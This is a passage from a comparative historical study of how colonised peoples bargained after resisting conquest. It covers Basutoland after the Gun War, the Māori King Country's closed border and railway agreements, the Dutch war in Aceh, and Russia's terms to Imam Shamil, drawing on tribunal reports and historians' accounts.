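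This removed the original cause of the war but did not restore the Cape's authority. In the northern district of Leribe, Molapo's sons Jonathan and Joel were fighting to succeed him. People fled across the border with their cattle, and President Brand demanded that the Cape and Britain control the frontier, as they had promised in 1869. In 1883 the Cape's prime minister, Thomas Scanlen, offered to let the chiefs run all internal affairs except murder cases and cases involving Europeans. Letsie accepted, but Masopha and other chiefs stayed away from the assembly called to discuss the offer. The British prime minister, William Gladstone, told the House of Commons that only about 2,000 people had attended, according to Hansard.

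The Cape was now offering the Basotho more self-government than they had before the war, but no Basotho leader could accept on behalf of the whole country. In September 1883 the Cape parliament passed the Disannexation Act to give up Basutoland.

Derby had already explained to the Lords why London would probably have to take Basutoland back. Britain could veto the act, but the Cape could simply withdraw its officials. If Britain left the Basotho independent, he expected the disorder that had led to the annexation of 1868 to return. So he was willing to resume control if the Basotho clearly wanted it and helped to pay for it. The Cape would have to contribute the equivalent of its customs duties on goods bound for Basutoland, and the Free State would have to keep order on its own side of the border. He promised the Basotho "Home Rule in the strictest sense of the word", using their own machinery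 of government.

Most of the chiefs agreed at an assembly in November. Letsie begged the Queen not to abandon them, while Masopha held his own meeting and asked for complete independence. The British government had said it could not take over a divided people, but it did so in March 1884.

### The people who obeyed

Basotho who handed in their guns received tickets, so their neighbours called them *matikiti*. They were soon worse off than the rebels. The government had disarmed its supporters and could not protect them, so Griffith hurriedly told his magistrates to lend some of the guns back. By August 1880, before the invasion began, rebels were seizing the property of those who had obeyed.

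At an assembly in 1881 Tlali, a half-brother of Letsie who had defended the government's headquarters, complained that loyal Basotho had lost lives and property and received no compensation. Letsie and Lerotholi made their followers return livestock, fields and villages, but not in the area that Masopha controlled. In Leribe, Jonathan had sided with the government. Joel's men burned the villages of Jonathan's people in 1883, and Jonathan's people fled into the Free State, which then drove them out. Letsie recognised Jonathan as the district's rightful chief that year, but the violence continued. Tlali and another of Letsie's half-brothers, Sofonia, accepted land outside Basutoland and never moved back.

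If the chiefs did plan to divide the risk between rebels and loyalists, the loyalists suffered badly for it. The Cape could offer them little because it had to win the war to keep its promise of protection.

### Military success, mountains or London?

Military success cannot explain the bargain of 1868, when the Basotho were losing, but it explains much more about the outcome in 1884. In 1879 and 1880 the Cape tried to disarm the Basotho and sell Quthing. By 1884 the same chiefs, facing the same colony, had kept both their guns and the district. The kingdom's strength before the war cannot by itself account for this change, since the kingdom was just as strong when the Cape made its demands.

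The mountains helped the Basotho, especially in the 1860s. Masopha's hold on Thaba Bosiu also made Robinson's award much harder to enforce. But Moorosi had a mountain fortress too, and the Cape captured it after several months. Much of the fighting in the Gun War was around magistrates' posts in the lowlands, where the Basotho relied on their horsemen.

The quarrel between London and the Cape mattered because it left the settlers to pay for the war. In a House of Commons question recorded in Hansard in August 1883, an MP contrasted Basutoland, which the Cape had failed to conquer, with territories beyond the Kei River, which it had conquered with the help of British troops. The Basotho might well have lost if London had sent troops against them too.

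London's refusal was not enough on its own. Snell's *The Making of 'Loyals' and 'Rebels'* (2016) studies the Transkei peoples who rebelled against the Cape in the same year. The colony suppressed their revolt fairly quickly because men from the Bhaca, Hlubi and other chiefdoms fought on its side. The Mpondomise, one of the rebel peoples, lost much of their land, and their chief Mhlontlo spent 23 years in exile. The Cape had no comparable support in Basutoland, where it had already disarmed many of its allies.

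The Basotho most likely kept their chiefs, guns and remaining land because their fighting made Cape rule too expensive and London's refusal to help left the Cape to pay for it. Britain took the country back only because it also feared what would follow if it left the Basotho alone beside the Free State.

### What direct British rule gave and cost

The new resident commissioner, Colonel Marshal Clarke, brought only two officers from England, so he had to govern through the chiefs. White settlers could not acquire land in Basutoland. Each household paid a hut tax of ten shillings, half the rate the Cape had tried to impose in 1879.

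The chiefs kept their offices but not complete control over who held them. When Letsie died in 1891, the British confirmed Lerotholi as paramount chief, although Letsie had preferred another son, and they intervened in later successions too. They wanted to govern through one strong ruler. In 1898 they pressed Lerotholi to attack his uncle Masopha, who had defied the Cape on Thaba Bosiu for years. Several dozen people died in a short battle, and Masopha lost the mountain.

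Britain was strengthening the chiefs, and commoners had few ways to restrain them. The Basutoland National Council, which wrote down Moshoeshoe's laws in 1903, had a hundred members but could only advise the British resident commissioner. Teachers and clerks from the mission schools founded the Basutoland Progressive Association in 1907 and came to see the council as a group of chiefs looking after their own interests.

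The Basotho kept their remaining land but did not stay prosperous on it. Immigrants from neighbouring territories arrived in the 1870s and 1880s, and by the 1890s families were farming steep mountainsides once used only for summer grazing. Drought lasted from 1894 to 1898, and a cattle plague killed about 80 per cent of the herds. As more men left to earn wages, their wives stayed to work shrinking fields and keep the family's claim to them. Drought and disease would have struck under any government, but the border drawn in 1869 had left the Basotho with less land to fall back on, and they needed cash for the hut tax.

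Even so, their leaders thought the arrangement was worth defending. When Britain planned to unite its South African colonies, the chiefs petitioned King Edward VII in 1908 to leave Basutoland out, and it remained under the Crown when the Union of South Africa formed in 1910.

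## What did twenty years of closed borders gain in the Māori King Country?

The Basotho won their second bargain by beating a settler army, but the Māori of the King Country lost a war in 1864. For about twenty years afterward, they kept the government out of the land they still held. British troops had done much of the fighting in that war, but New Zealand's settler government had to decide whether to start another.

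### War and confiscation

In 1840 several chiefs from the district signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Its Māori text gave the British Crown *kāwanatanga*, a right to govern, and guaranteed the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, full authority over their communities and property. Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, a leading Waikato chief, refused to sign. In the late 1850s a group of tribes made him the first Māori king, hoping to keep their land and authority. His son Tāwhiao succeeded him.

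War began in Taranaki in 1860, when the government tried to buy land at Waitara without the consent of all its owners and sent soldiers to enforce the purchase. Ngāti Maniapoto, whose lands lay south of the Waikato, joined those resisting. According to the Waitangi Tribunal's 2019 summary, *Tribunal finds serious Treaty breaches in report on Te Rohe Pōtae claims*, the government then decided it had to destroy the King movement's authority. It fuelled false rumours that Ngāti Maniapoto were about to attack Auckland, and in July 1863 it sent troops into the Waikato. The Tribunal puts the invading force at around 18,000. The movement's leaders repeatedly tried to negotiate, but the government rebuffed them. At Ōrākau in 1864, troops massacred Māori who were trying to escape a besieged fort.

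The government then confiscated about 1.2 million acres in the Waikato, including some Ngāti Maniapoto land. Crown Law's *Crown Statement of Position and Concessions* (2012), which sets out the government's legal position, accepted that the invasion and confiscation were unjust and had led to King Country Māori being unfairly labelled as rebels.

### Behind the Pūniu River

Tāwhiao and his people moved south across the Pūniu River to live with Ngāti Maniapoto, their allies since the 1830s. From 1866 the two groups enforced a border, or *aukati*, around the land the government had not taken. Māori call this district Te Rohe Pōtae, after a story that Tāwhiao put his hat on a map to show how far his authority reached. *Overview Submissions* (Bennion, Black and Whiley, 2015), by three lawyers for the Māori claimants, gives the district's area as 1,931,136 acres and describes the Pūniu as in effect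 a "cease fire" line.

Inside the border, chiefs governed their own people. Government surveyors mostly stayed out, and so did the Native Land Court, which was turning tribal land elsewhere into individual titles that the holders could sell. Some Māori killed Europeans and said they did it to defend the border. Criminal suspects also fled into the district to escape colonial law.

The government claimed legal sovereignty over the King Country throughout but, according to Crown Law, did not try to enforce its authority there because it feared a violent reaction. Britain had withdrawn its last regiment in 1870, so the colony would have had to fight and pay for any new war itself. Ministers also wanted a railway through the district to link Auckland and Wellington. In 1882 the premier, John Hall, warned that pressing too hard for a survey could delay the line for a long time.

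In 1885, some politicians wanted to take land along the railway and compensate the owners afterwards. John Ballance, then native minister, replied in a speech that using force would cost the colony far more than buying the land, even at a high price. *Summary of Comments on Part 2 of the Marr Report* (Loveridge 2012), a historian's report for Crown Law, quotes the speech.

Fear of another war may not fully explain why the government didn't invade the King Country. It had already taken the Waikato plains, and it probably had less use for the hillier country to the south until it planned the railway.

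### The offers to Tāwhiao

Donald McLean, who became native minister in 1869, tried to win the King movement over by negotiation. At Waitomo in 1875 he proposed that Tāwhiao should exercise authority over the tribes in the district that already recognised him. Tāwhiao would choose chiefs to help him keep order, and the government would support him, build him a house at Kāwhia and grant him "certain portions of land" on the Waipā and Waikato rivers.

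This would have been a form of indirect rule, but the two sides never agreed exactly what Tāwhiao's authority would cover. Crown Law denies that the proposals would have put the district's affairs beyond the reach of Parliament or the colonial courts. The proposals also fell well short of Tāwhiao's main demand, the return of the confiscated land.

Sir George Grey, a former governor who had become premier, discussed similar proposals with Tāwhiao in 1878. When they met again at Te Kōpua in May 1879, Tāwhiao was no longer willing to settle on those terms. On the sixth day of the meeting, Grey gave the chiefs until ten o'clock the next morning to accept or discuss them. They did neither, and he withdrew the offer.

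In July 1881 Tāwhiao came to the border settlement of Alexandra and laid down his guns before Major William Mair, a government official, to declare that the fighting was over. This did not settle who had authority in the King Country or what would happen to the confiscated land.

At Whatiwhatihoe in October 1882, Tāwhiao asked the government to renew the 1875 and 1878 proposals. The native minister, John Bryce, instead offered him an official position and the return of some confiscated land, on condition that he accept the Queen's sovereignty and laws. Tāwhiao wanted to leave the question of sovereignty open, as the earlier talks had largely done. Bryce set a deadline of 4 November, and the offer lapsed.

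The best offer of local authority therefore came in 1875, when memories of the war were fresher and the King movement was more united. It is less clear that Tāwhiao should have taken it, because the government could have changed the arrangement later, as it did with other promises, and accepting it might have weakened his people's claim to the rest of the Waikato.

### Ngāti Maniapoto negotiate separately

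Tāwhiao's people had lost most of their land, while Ngāti Maniapoto still owned much of theirs. Tāwhiao's main way to pressure the government was to keep the border closed, but the land this put at risk belonged largely to others. Cathy Marr, a historian who reported to the Tribunal's inquiry, writes that by March 1883 the chiefs believed further resistance would bring their communities loss and suffering. They wanted a peaceful way to secure their boundary and go on managing the land inside it.

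Early in 1883, Ngāti Maniapoto and their neighbours began to negotiate separately from the King movement. Bennion and colleagues report the claimants' argument that the two groups had the same constitutional aim, autonomy. That may well be right, but they had different amounts of land left to lose. Crown Law says that officials saw the split as a major step towards opening the district, though it denies that they set out to cause divisions. The split also let the government seek permission for its railway without returning any of the Waikato.

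On 14 March 1883 a group of Ngāti Maniapoto turned back a government surveyor, Charles Hursthouse. Bryce telegraphed the chief Rewi Maniapoto to say that he could clear his own path, but it would be better if Rewi did it. Crown Law describes the telegram as a request for help, but someone who had lived through the invasion of 1863 could reasonably have taken it as a threat. Two days later Rewi, Wahanui and other chiefs allowed Hursthouse to look for a railway route.

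Historians disagree about what else the two sides agreed that day. Marr argues that they made a solemn compact, under which the chiefs cooperated over the railway in return for steps towards recognising their territory and authority. Loveridge finds much less in the letters exchanged at the time. In them, the chiefs permitted an exploratory survey, asked the government to hold off other surveys and said they would petition Parliament. Bryce promised to consider their proposals carefully. Loveridge's account fits the letters better, but it does not show what the chiefs understood by later assurances.

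The petition followed in June 1883. The chiefs asked Parliament to make their land "absolutely inalienable by sale" and to free them from the Land Court, whose sittings they associated with fraud and drunkenness. They also wanted recognition of *mana whakahaere*, their authority over their territories. In the Waitangi Tribunal's inquiry transcript *Hearing Week One* (2012), Harold Maniapoto, a descendant, says that the 412 signatories did not need help governing Māori but wanted the government to control the settlers.

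Parliament responded with two laws that year. The Native Committees Act allowed elected Māori committees to settle disputes worth up to £20 and to investigate land titles, but they could only report their findings to the Land Court. The Native Land Laws Amendment Act kept most lawyers out of the court and banned private land deals until forty days after the court had decided who owned the land. The ban did not apply to the government's land agents.

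Parliament could have gone further, because the constitution that Britain gave New Zealand in 1852 provided for districts in which Māori could live under their own laws. Crown Law knows of no legal obstacle to creating one in the King Country, but cites practical difficulties, including widespread opposition from settlers. The government never created such a district anywhere.

### A railway without a land sale

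In the last weeks of 1883 Bryce told the chiefs that he could not hold back the Land Court much longer if other people applied to it. The chiefs agreed to a government survey of their outer boundary, which did not yet require either side to give way. The Waitangi Tribunal says the chiefs regarded the survey as a first step towards recognition of their authority within the boundary, while for Bryce it prepared the way for a court hearing, after which the court could divide the land among smaller groups and then individuals.

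In 1884 Parliament banned private land purchases across a large area around the planned railway. Only the government could buy there, supposedly as a temporary safeguard until Parliament passed a better land law. That December, after a petition with 1,400 Māori signatures, the government also banned liquor licences in most of the King Country.

Ballance, by then native minister, met the chiefs at Kihikihi in February 1885. He said he was not anxious for the government to buy land and that the owners would decide what to do with it. He also described a new system of boards to manage sales and leases. The chiefs agreed to let the railway through, and the government did not make them sell land for settlement as part of the bargain. Ballance's opponents in Parliament repeatedly attacked him for this.

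According to Waatea News' *Tribunal puts Te Ohāki Tapu back on table* (2019), Wahanui had told the government to look neither left nor right as it came through. Māori call the agreements of 1883 to 1885 Te Ōhākī Tapu, "the sacred word". On paper, King Country Māori had done much better than the Waikato tribes had in 1864. The government had confiscated no land south of the Pūniu and had promised to let owners make their own decisions about their land.

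### How long the promises lasted

The promises had little practical effect. Ballance's bill for land boards lapsed in 1885, while the government's monopoly on buying land stayed in force. In October Ngāti Tūwharetoa, whose territory overlapped the new boundary, applied to the Land Court for title to a large block. Whanganui chiefs made a similar application in December. Both applied partly to protect themselves from their neighbours' claims. The government had the power to stop the hearings but did not.

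The Land Court opened at Ōtorohanga in 1886. It awarded most of the district to five tribes and over the next twenty years divided it among smaller groups. In its 2018 summary, the Waitangi Tribunal found that the court gave individuals titles against the express wishes of King Country Māori, and that this broke up the land and damaged their communities. An 1886 law would have let committees of owners control sales and leases, which the chiefs would probably have accepted, but Parliament repealed it before the district could use it.

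The government began buying land on a large scale in 1890. Between 1889 and 1906 the court awarded the government about 644,452 acres, compared with fewer than 19,422 acres for private buyers. Owners could not invite rival bids, and in 1897 they petitioned for the right to sell or lease to anyone they chose. Some also had to give up unreasonably large areas to pay for surveys.

By December 1891 Ballance was premier, and he warned King Country Māori that the government would not let them "hold the keys of the country" while settlers' work raised the value of Māori land. He also threatened to tax that land. Some historians think he had already misled them in 1885, and Alan Ward accused him of deliberate deception. Loveridge replies that the government had announced in 1884 that it would buy land in the wider railway district, and that Ballance never promised not to buy land in the King Country.

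Ballance's sincerity may not have mattered much. The chiefs had opened the border, their best protection, in return for laws that any later parliament could change, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem. The railway also made their land more valuable and the district easier to enter, so the concession itself strengthened the government.

Māori ownership of the district fell as follows:

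| Year | Share of the district that Māori still owned |
|---|---|
| 1909 | About half |
| 1922 | About 28 per cent |
| 1966 | 18 per cent |
| 2010 | About 12 per cent |

The first three figures come from the Waitangi Tribunal and the last from Bennion and colleagues. The 2010 figure includes only land with the legal status of Māori land. Between 1967 and 1974 the government removed that status from some blocks without immediately changing their owners, so Māori may have owned rather more than 12 per cent.

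### The Tribunal's findings and the Crown's reply

According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Te Mana Whatu Ahuru* (2020), the bargain of the 1880s was that Māori would let the railway through and the government would preserve Māori authority over their land and affairs. The Tribunal found that the government did not keep its side. It had concluded in 2018 that the government's negotiators were at times dishonest and misleading.

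Crown Law accepted part of this case in 2012, at an early stage of the inquiry. It said the government had led King Country Māori to expect a free market in land, regulated by boards, if they wished to sell. It also accepted that the government had then breached the Treaty of Waitangi by using its monopoly and aggressive tactics to buy land in the 1890s, and that the land laws should have let communities hold their land collectively before 1894. But it did not accept that buying land was itself a breach, or that the government had recognised a separate Māori authority.

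The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Crown Law has good grounds for saying that ministers avoided formally recognising Māori self-government. But ministers also knew that the chiefs wanted to control their own land, and gave assurances that made the railway easier to accept.

The ban on liquor licences lasted longest, until 1954. Illegal sales continued, however, and the district had no more than seven police officers between 1900 and 1930. Some Māori leaders came to want licences in the 1890s. Later campaigners claimed that the government had made a sacred pact in the 1880s never to allow licensed sales, but two official investigations found no such agreement. In 1949 a vote among King Country Māori fell just short of the 60 per cent needed to end the ban. Five years later a poll of all residents ended it, with the support of more than 60 per cent of Māori voters. The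 government had kept the ban in place without giving Māori control over it, and the Waitangi Tribunal found that the loss of self-government mattered especially in relation to alcohol.

### Preserved or postponed?

The best comparison is with the confiscated land just north of the Pūniu. People there lost their land within three years of the war, while most owners in the King Country kept theirs until at least the 1890s and received some payment when they sold. The border probably explains much of that difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because the government chose to invade the Waikato first and may have wanted that land more.

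Māori eventually lost most of the land. More than 640,000 acres, a third of the district, passed out of their ownership between 1890 and 1905 alone. Self-government mostly ended when the border opened, though the King movement and tribal leadership survived. In 1903 Ngāti Maniapoto agreed to form a council of elders to promote unity among their people.

The Māori language declined for much of the twentieth century. The Waitangi Tribunal links this to the loss of land and authority, and to state schools that put assimilation first and sometimes punished children physically. The border probably protected the language for a generation, while Māori ran their own communities and few settlers lived among them. That protection did not extend to children who grew up after the railway, the land sales and the schools arrived.

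Twenty years of self-government had some value for the people who lived through them, even though their grandchildren inherited much less land. The negotiations also left petitions, letters and recorded promises that later generations could use in the claims that led to a settlement in 2022.

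## What did Aceh get for thirty years of war?

New Zealand's government left the King Country alone partly because the colony would have had to pay for another war itself. The Dutch, by contrast, could pass much of the cost of fighting Aceh on to the peasants of Java, who supplied much of the East Indies' revenue and had no say in how long the war lasted. *Promise, pretence and pragmatism* (Manse 2021), a study of colonial taxation, quotes an anonymous Dutch writer who complained in 1899 that the war had devoured 800 million guilders taken from the Javanese. That figure comes from a polemic, but the war had already cost more than 70 million guilders by 1877. Because other people bore so much of this cost, the Dutch had less reason to settle than the total suggests.

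### What the Dutch demanded in 1873

Aceh was a sultanate at the northern tip of Sumatra that had grown rich on pepper. In 1824 the Dutch promised Britain that they would respect Aceh's independence. Britain released them from the promise in 1871, in a deal that also gave Britain the Dutch posts on Africa's Gold Coast. The sultan then sought help from American, French and Italian diplomats and from the Ottoman Empire, but got none. The Dutch treated his requests as a breach of their 1857 friendship treaty with Aceh.

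In *Perang Aceh* (1985), the Dutch journalist Paul van 't Veer describes a disagreement among Dutch officials over what to demand from Aceh. James Loudon, the governor-general on Java, wanted to make the sultan choose between recognising Dutch sovereignty and war. The colonial minister in The Hague preferred to ask first for an explanation and a treaty. Loudon was in a hurry, partly because of a false report that an American squadron was sailing for Aceh. The sultan's court stalled through a week of negotiations, and Loudon's envoy declared war on 26 March 1873.

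The nearby sultanates of East Sumatra suggest what Aceh could have kept by submitting. Between 1858 and 1863, under Dutch pressure, their rulers signed contracts giving up the right to levy various taxes in return for regular payments. By the 1880s the sultan of Siak was receiving 40,000 guilders in compensation. The sultans kept their thrones and courts, but Manse finds that they steadily lost power as the Dutch took charge of successions, law and trade.

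A similar contract would probably have preserved Aceh's sultanate, though not its independence. But it might not have brought peace, because the sultan had executive power only in Great Aceh, the district around his capital. Elsewhere the *uleebalang*, territorial chiefs who lived largely on trade duties, ran their own ports and competed with him for revenue. Some of them might have kept fighting regardless of what he signed.

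### A war with nobody to sign a peace

The first Dutch expedition lost its general, had nearly 500 of its 3,000 men killed or wounded, and left after 17 days ashore. A second expedition captured the palace in January 1874, and the sultan died of cholera soon afterwards. The Dutch commander declared the sultanate abolished and Aceh annexed. Acehnese leaders enthroned a boy, Muhammad Daud, the following year, but by then the Dutch were offering terms to individuals instead of to a state.

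Habib Abdurrahman az-Zahir, an Arab scholar and merchant who had become the sultan's chief minister and led the mission to the Ottomans, got some of the best terms. According to Mehmet Özay's biographical article in Studia Islamika (2020), he wanted a peace agreement from March 1874, but the Dutch were not interested, so he went back to the war. In October 1878 he surrendered in return for $1,000 a month and exile in Arabia. Four years of fighting may have raised the price of his surrender, but the Dutch paid only him. Within a few years the *ulama*, Aceh's Islamic scholars and teachers, had revived the resistance, inflicting even greater losses on the Dutch.

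Between 1874 and 1884, the Dutch got some chiefs to sign agreements giving the colonial government the right to levy trade duties, but chiefs outside Great Aceh often ignored these agreements. In 1884 the Dutch army withdrew behind a line of forts around the capital. Much of Aceh therefore continued to govern itself, as New Zealand's King Country did at the time, though with fighting nearby.

In Aceh, the Dutch could not trust the weaker side's promises, whereas Fearon's commitment problem concerns promises by the stronger side. Teuku Umar, a west coast chief, repeatedly submitted and changed sides. In the early 1890s he offered to fight the *ulama*, and the Dutch governor bought him guns and ammunition with local tax revenue. In 1896 Umar turned against the Dutch again. After that, Dutch officials wanted agreements they could enforce themselves.

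### The Short Declaration

The new policy came largely from Christiaan Snouck Hurgronje, a Dutch scholar of Islam who had lived in Mecca. In *The Achehnese*, Snouck Hurgronje (1906) recalls that the colonial government sent him to Aceh in July 1891 to study religion's role in Acehnese politics. He concluded that the government would have to defeat the *ulama*, who were fighting for their faith, but could win over the chiefs, who had ports and incomes to protect. He thought the sultan unimportant and advised against negotiating with him.

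J.B. van Heutsz, who became governor of Aceh in 1898, followed most of this advice. He attacked the *ulama* and their followers district by district and installed cooperative chiefs behind his troops. Each chief outside Great Aceh had to sign a Short Declaration, which Snouck had drafted. More than 100 did so. It had three points:

- The chief's territory was part of the Dutch East Indies.
- He would obey the governor-general's orders and keep law and order.
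- He would have no relations with foreign states.

The declaration left the chiefs in office and did not mention taxes. Snouck wanted them to keep earning income from trade because he feared that a fixed allowance would leave them with no interest in developing their districts. But a chief who had promised to obey every order had no written protection if the government later ordered him to give up that income. The older contracts at least listed what each side could levy.

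The government soon used this freedom. In 1906 it banned the chiefs from levying anything except a pepper duty of at most 10 per cent. From 1908 it set up local treasuries, which separated a chief's private income from public money and paid him a salary. By 1912 every district had one, and the governor also ordered that a quarter of certain court fines go into them. The declaration had protected the chiefs' offices much better than their revenue, and Manse concludes that they had lost their financial independence completely.

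### The surrenders of 1903

Van Heutsz soon stopped ignoring the sultan, Muhammad Daud, who had escaped into the Gayo highlands after a defeat in 1901. In 1902 Dutch troops captured Daud's principal wife and, a month later, another wife and one of his sons. The Dutch gave him a month to surrender or see his family exiled. He asked whether they would exile him too, and Van Heutsz grudgingly said they would not, against Snouck's advice. Daud told his chiefs to keep fighting and surrendered on 10 January 1903. Panglima Polem, the most powerful chief still resisting, surrendered in September.

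Daud received a house and 1,200 guilders a month, but the Dutch did not restore the sultanate. He is called a "pretender" in a caption in the English edition of Snouck's book. Manse reports that a retired major, L.W.A. Kessler, had argued in 1899 for ending the war by restoring the sultan under Dutch authority. A group of army officers later made a similar proposal. Anthony Reid, a historian of Aceh whom Manse quotes, thought that abolishing the sultanate made a peaceful outcome impossible.

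Sultan Daud's personal terms lasted four years. In 1907 the government accused him of helping to plan attacks and exiled him, first to Java and then to Ambon. The charge may have been true, but G.C.E. van Daalen, the governor who pressed it, had a reason to blame Daud, because critics were attributing the unrest to a tax Van Daalen wanted to introduce. Daud never ruled again and died in Batavia in 1939.

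### The dead and displaced

Van 't Veer puts the number of dead at more than 100,000. The historian Adrian Vickers estimates that 50,000 to 60,000 Acehnese died from violence and disease, while another estimate puts the Acehnese dead at 60,000 to 70,000. Vickers estimates that the Dutch side lost about 2,000 soldiers in combat and more than 35,000 soldiers and labourers to disease.

These figures are closer than they look, because van 't Veer's total appears to cover both sides and Vickers's add up to at least 87,000. The figures for Acehnese deaths are probably less reliable, since an army usually counts its own dead more carefully than its enemy's. About 10,000 Acehnese also fled to Malaya.

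Some of the worst killing came after the sultan had surrendered. In 1904 Lieutenant Colonel Van Daalen led about 200 soldiers and 450 convict labourers through the valleys of the Gayo and Alas, two highland peoples of the interior. In five months his men killed 2,902 people, including 1,159 women and children, and lost 26 of their own. Later estimates put the dead at a quarter to a third of the valleys' population.

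At the Alas village of Kuto Reh, Van Daalen's soldiers shot 313 men, 189 women and 59 children with modern rifles in less than an hour and a half. The defenders had about 75 old muzzle-loaders. Van Daalen's adjutant described fanatical resistance, but van 't Veer used the adjutant's account to show that nobody attacked the column on the march or in camp. The column fought for about 14 days in all, at villages that Van Daalen chose. He could have besieged them, but he was in a hurry and wanted to make an example of them. Van Daalen later wrote that at Kuto Reh he had threatened to have some of his subordinates shot because they would not stop firing.

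The Gayo and Alas faced a choice between complete surrender and death. Nothing in the lowland chiefs' agreements protected them.

Heavy fighting in Aceh continued until about 1910, and smaller attacks went on for decades. According to Van 't Veer, an officer named Hans Christoffel responded to sabotage of the railway by searching the villages along the line at night and chalking a cross on any house where the husband was away. The next morning he shot the men who could not satisfactorily explain why they had been out. In the 1910s and 1920s Acehnese killed about 120 Europeans in seemingly random attacks, which Dutch officials preferred to explain as a kind of madness.

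### Who gained?

The chiefs who signed did best. Manse notes that they had better salaries and more secure positions than the aristocracies of Java and Ambon, because the Dutch needed them against the *ulama*. Chiefs in districts with oil also received royalties. Continued resistance by some Acehnese therefore improved the terms for those who had stopped fighting.

This arrangement hurt ordinary people. Before the war the chiefs had needed followers, and villagers could bargain with them over what they owed. Now Dutch soldiers helped to collect the duties, and chiefs used their new authority to buy land and control markets. Basotho chiefs also took more from their subjects under British rule but stayed popular. Acehnese chiefs were much harder to forgive because many had sided with the Dutch during the war.

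The Dutch also introduced compulsory labour on a scale new to Aceh. They imposed it in Great Aceh in 1898, mainly to build roads and other works for the war, and extended it to the rest of Aceh in 1908. The maximum was 24 days a year in most districts, more than in neighbouring provinces, and 52 days in Great Aceh. Around 1880 the *Hikayat Perang Sabil*, an epic poem that called Acehnese to holy war, had warned that the Dutch would make everyone work for them one day in seven, which is almost exactly what happened in Great Aceh.

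Resistance did bring some relief from taxes. Snouck warned that a direct tax would cause trouble, and the Dutch parliament rejected a head tax for Aceh. Opponents of the tax feared for the peace and thought it unfair to charge the Acehnese for the war against them. Members of parliament had complained for years that Aceh paid much less than Java. But in 1907 the government included most of Aceh in a 2 per cent tax on incomes of 50 guilders or more, though officials found that most Acehnese earned less than that.

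The *ulama* had no place in the new government, but they kept their schools and their following. In the 1890s one governor proposed taking over the collection of *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, to cut off the *ulama*'s money. The government refused because it generally avoided interfering in religious institutions across the Indies. The survival of Islamic life in Aceh is therefore weak evidence that fighting protected it.

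Aceh rebelled again in 1942, shortly before the Japanese landed and Dutch rule there ended. The chiefs kept their power for only a few more years, until a revolt in 1945 and 1946 destroyed it.

### Would the Dutch have ruled through chiefs anyway?

Even without the war, the Dutch would very likely have governed Aceh through contracts with local rulers. This was their normal method long before 1873, because it cost less than a full administration, and they still used it elsewhere during the war. *Donggala 1898* (2021), a digitised Dutch parliamentary paper, lists new contracts from 1897 and 1898 with the rulers of Todjo, Kotawaringin and Kutai, all outside Sumatra, covering matters such as mining permits, arms imports and control of harbours.

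The war seems to have changed which local rulers the Dutch used and what they let them keep.

| | East Sumatra | Aceh outside Great Aceh | Great Aceh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to Dutch rule | Contracts under pressure, without a thirty-year war | Long war, then chiefs signed one by one | Invasion in 1873 and the longest occupation |
| Local rulers | Sultans and their nobles | More than 100 chiefs, with no sultan | Chiefs employed as Dutch officials |
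| Written terms | Long contracts listing rights and payments | Short Declaration | No self-government |

The Dutch governed Great Aceh directly, so the district that had been at war longest got the least self-government. Manse reports Reid's explanation that too few chiefs remained there to fill the posts. But Great Aceh also contained the capital and the main Dutch garrison, so the government might have wanted direct control anyway.

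The war may have affected other peoples too. The Dutch later used the Short Declaration elsewhere in the archipelago, including in places where people had fought much less. Rulers there signed the same open-ended promise of obedience, without the list of rights found in the older contracts.

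## Why did Russia leave Dagestan its customary law but expel the Circassians?

In the Caucasus, as in Aceh, the people who fought longest kept the least self-government. Russia finished conquering Dagestan and Chechnya in 1859, and a year later began governing Dagestan through village courts that applied local custom. The Circassians, farther west, fought on until 1864, and Russia expelled most of them to the Ottoman Empire.

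Mostly the same men directed both conquests. Prince Alexander Baryatinsky was the tsar's viceroy in the Caucasus, Dmitry Milyutin was his chief of staff and later war minister, and General Nikolai Evdokimov led the main campaigns. Their characters and prejudices alone therefore cannot explain why Russia treated the two peoples differently.

### The offer at Gunib

From 1834 Shamil, a Muslim scholar and the third imam to lead the resistance, ruled an Islamic state in the mountains of Dagestan and Chechnya. Takhnaeva (2018), in *Letter from Sheikh Sayyid Jamaluddin al-Husayni al-Ghazikumukhi al-Daghistani to Imam Shamil*, reconstructs his last negotiations from Russian letters and the memoirs of men on both sides.

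The government in St Petersburg wanted a settlement more than Baryatinsky, its commander in the Caucasus, did. After Evdokimov captured Shamil's capital, Vedeno, in April 1859, Tsar Alexander II suggested secret talks to offer Shamil a pardon and a comfortable life far from the Caucasus. The tsar feared a general European war and wanted the troops on his western border. Officials in the war ministry complained that the Caucasus was ruining Russia. Baryatinsky replied that even a "golden bridge" for Shamil would bring only a doubtful peace, because Russia would still have to subdue an armed population. In June he travelled to the capital and persuaded the tsar to let him keep his army until the end of 1861.

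Shamil was also looking for a way to end the war. After losing Vedeno he sent an agent to ask the Ottoman sultan whether another war with Russia was likely within a few years, because without one he would have to stop fighting. But in July most of Dagestan's communities submitted to the Russians one after another, and he retreated to the mountain of Gunib with a few hundred people. By 10 August, on the Russian calendar, up to 16,000 troops had surrounded him.

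Baryatinsky still offered terms on 20 August, promising a full pardon to everyone on the mountain. Shamil could go to Mecca with his family, and Russia would pay for the journey and support him there. In return he had to lay down his arms at once, and he and his sons had to promise in writing never to leave Mecca. These terms were generous to Shamil, but Russia gave up very little, since they granted Dagestan no land or self-government.

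Shamil did not trust the offer. In 1839, during the siege of another mountain, Akhulgo, he had handed over his son as a hostage and, as he remembered it, the Russians had broken their side of the bargain. He now asked to stay on Gunib for about a month while a messenger went to Istanbul, and he refused to come to Baryatinsky's camp. One of the two envoys he sent there believed Baryatinsky would keep his word, but the other called the offer the same deceit as at Akhulgo. On 22 August Shamil answered that his sabre was sharp and his hand ready. The Russians stormed Gunib three days later, and he surrendered after the offer had lapsed.

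### An honoured prisoner

Shamil eventually got most of what he had refused. *The Remaking of the Lion of Dagestan* (Barrett, 1994) describes how Alexander II embraced him and crowds filled his hotel in St Petersburg. He settled in Kaluga, south-west of Moscow, and swore allegiance to the tsar. Orlova Center's *Kogda sdalsya imam Shamil*, a popular account, puts his pension at 15,000 roubles a year and says the government rented a landowner's house for him. He repeatedly asked to go to Mecca, and the government let him leave in 1870. He died in Medina the next year.

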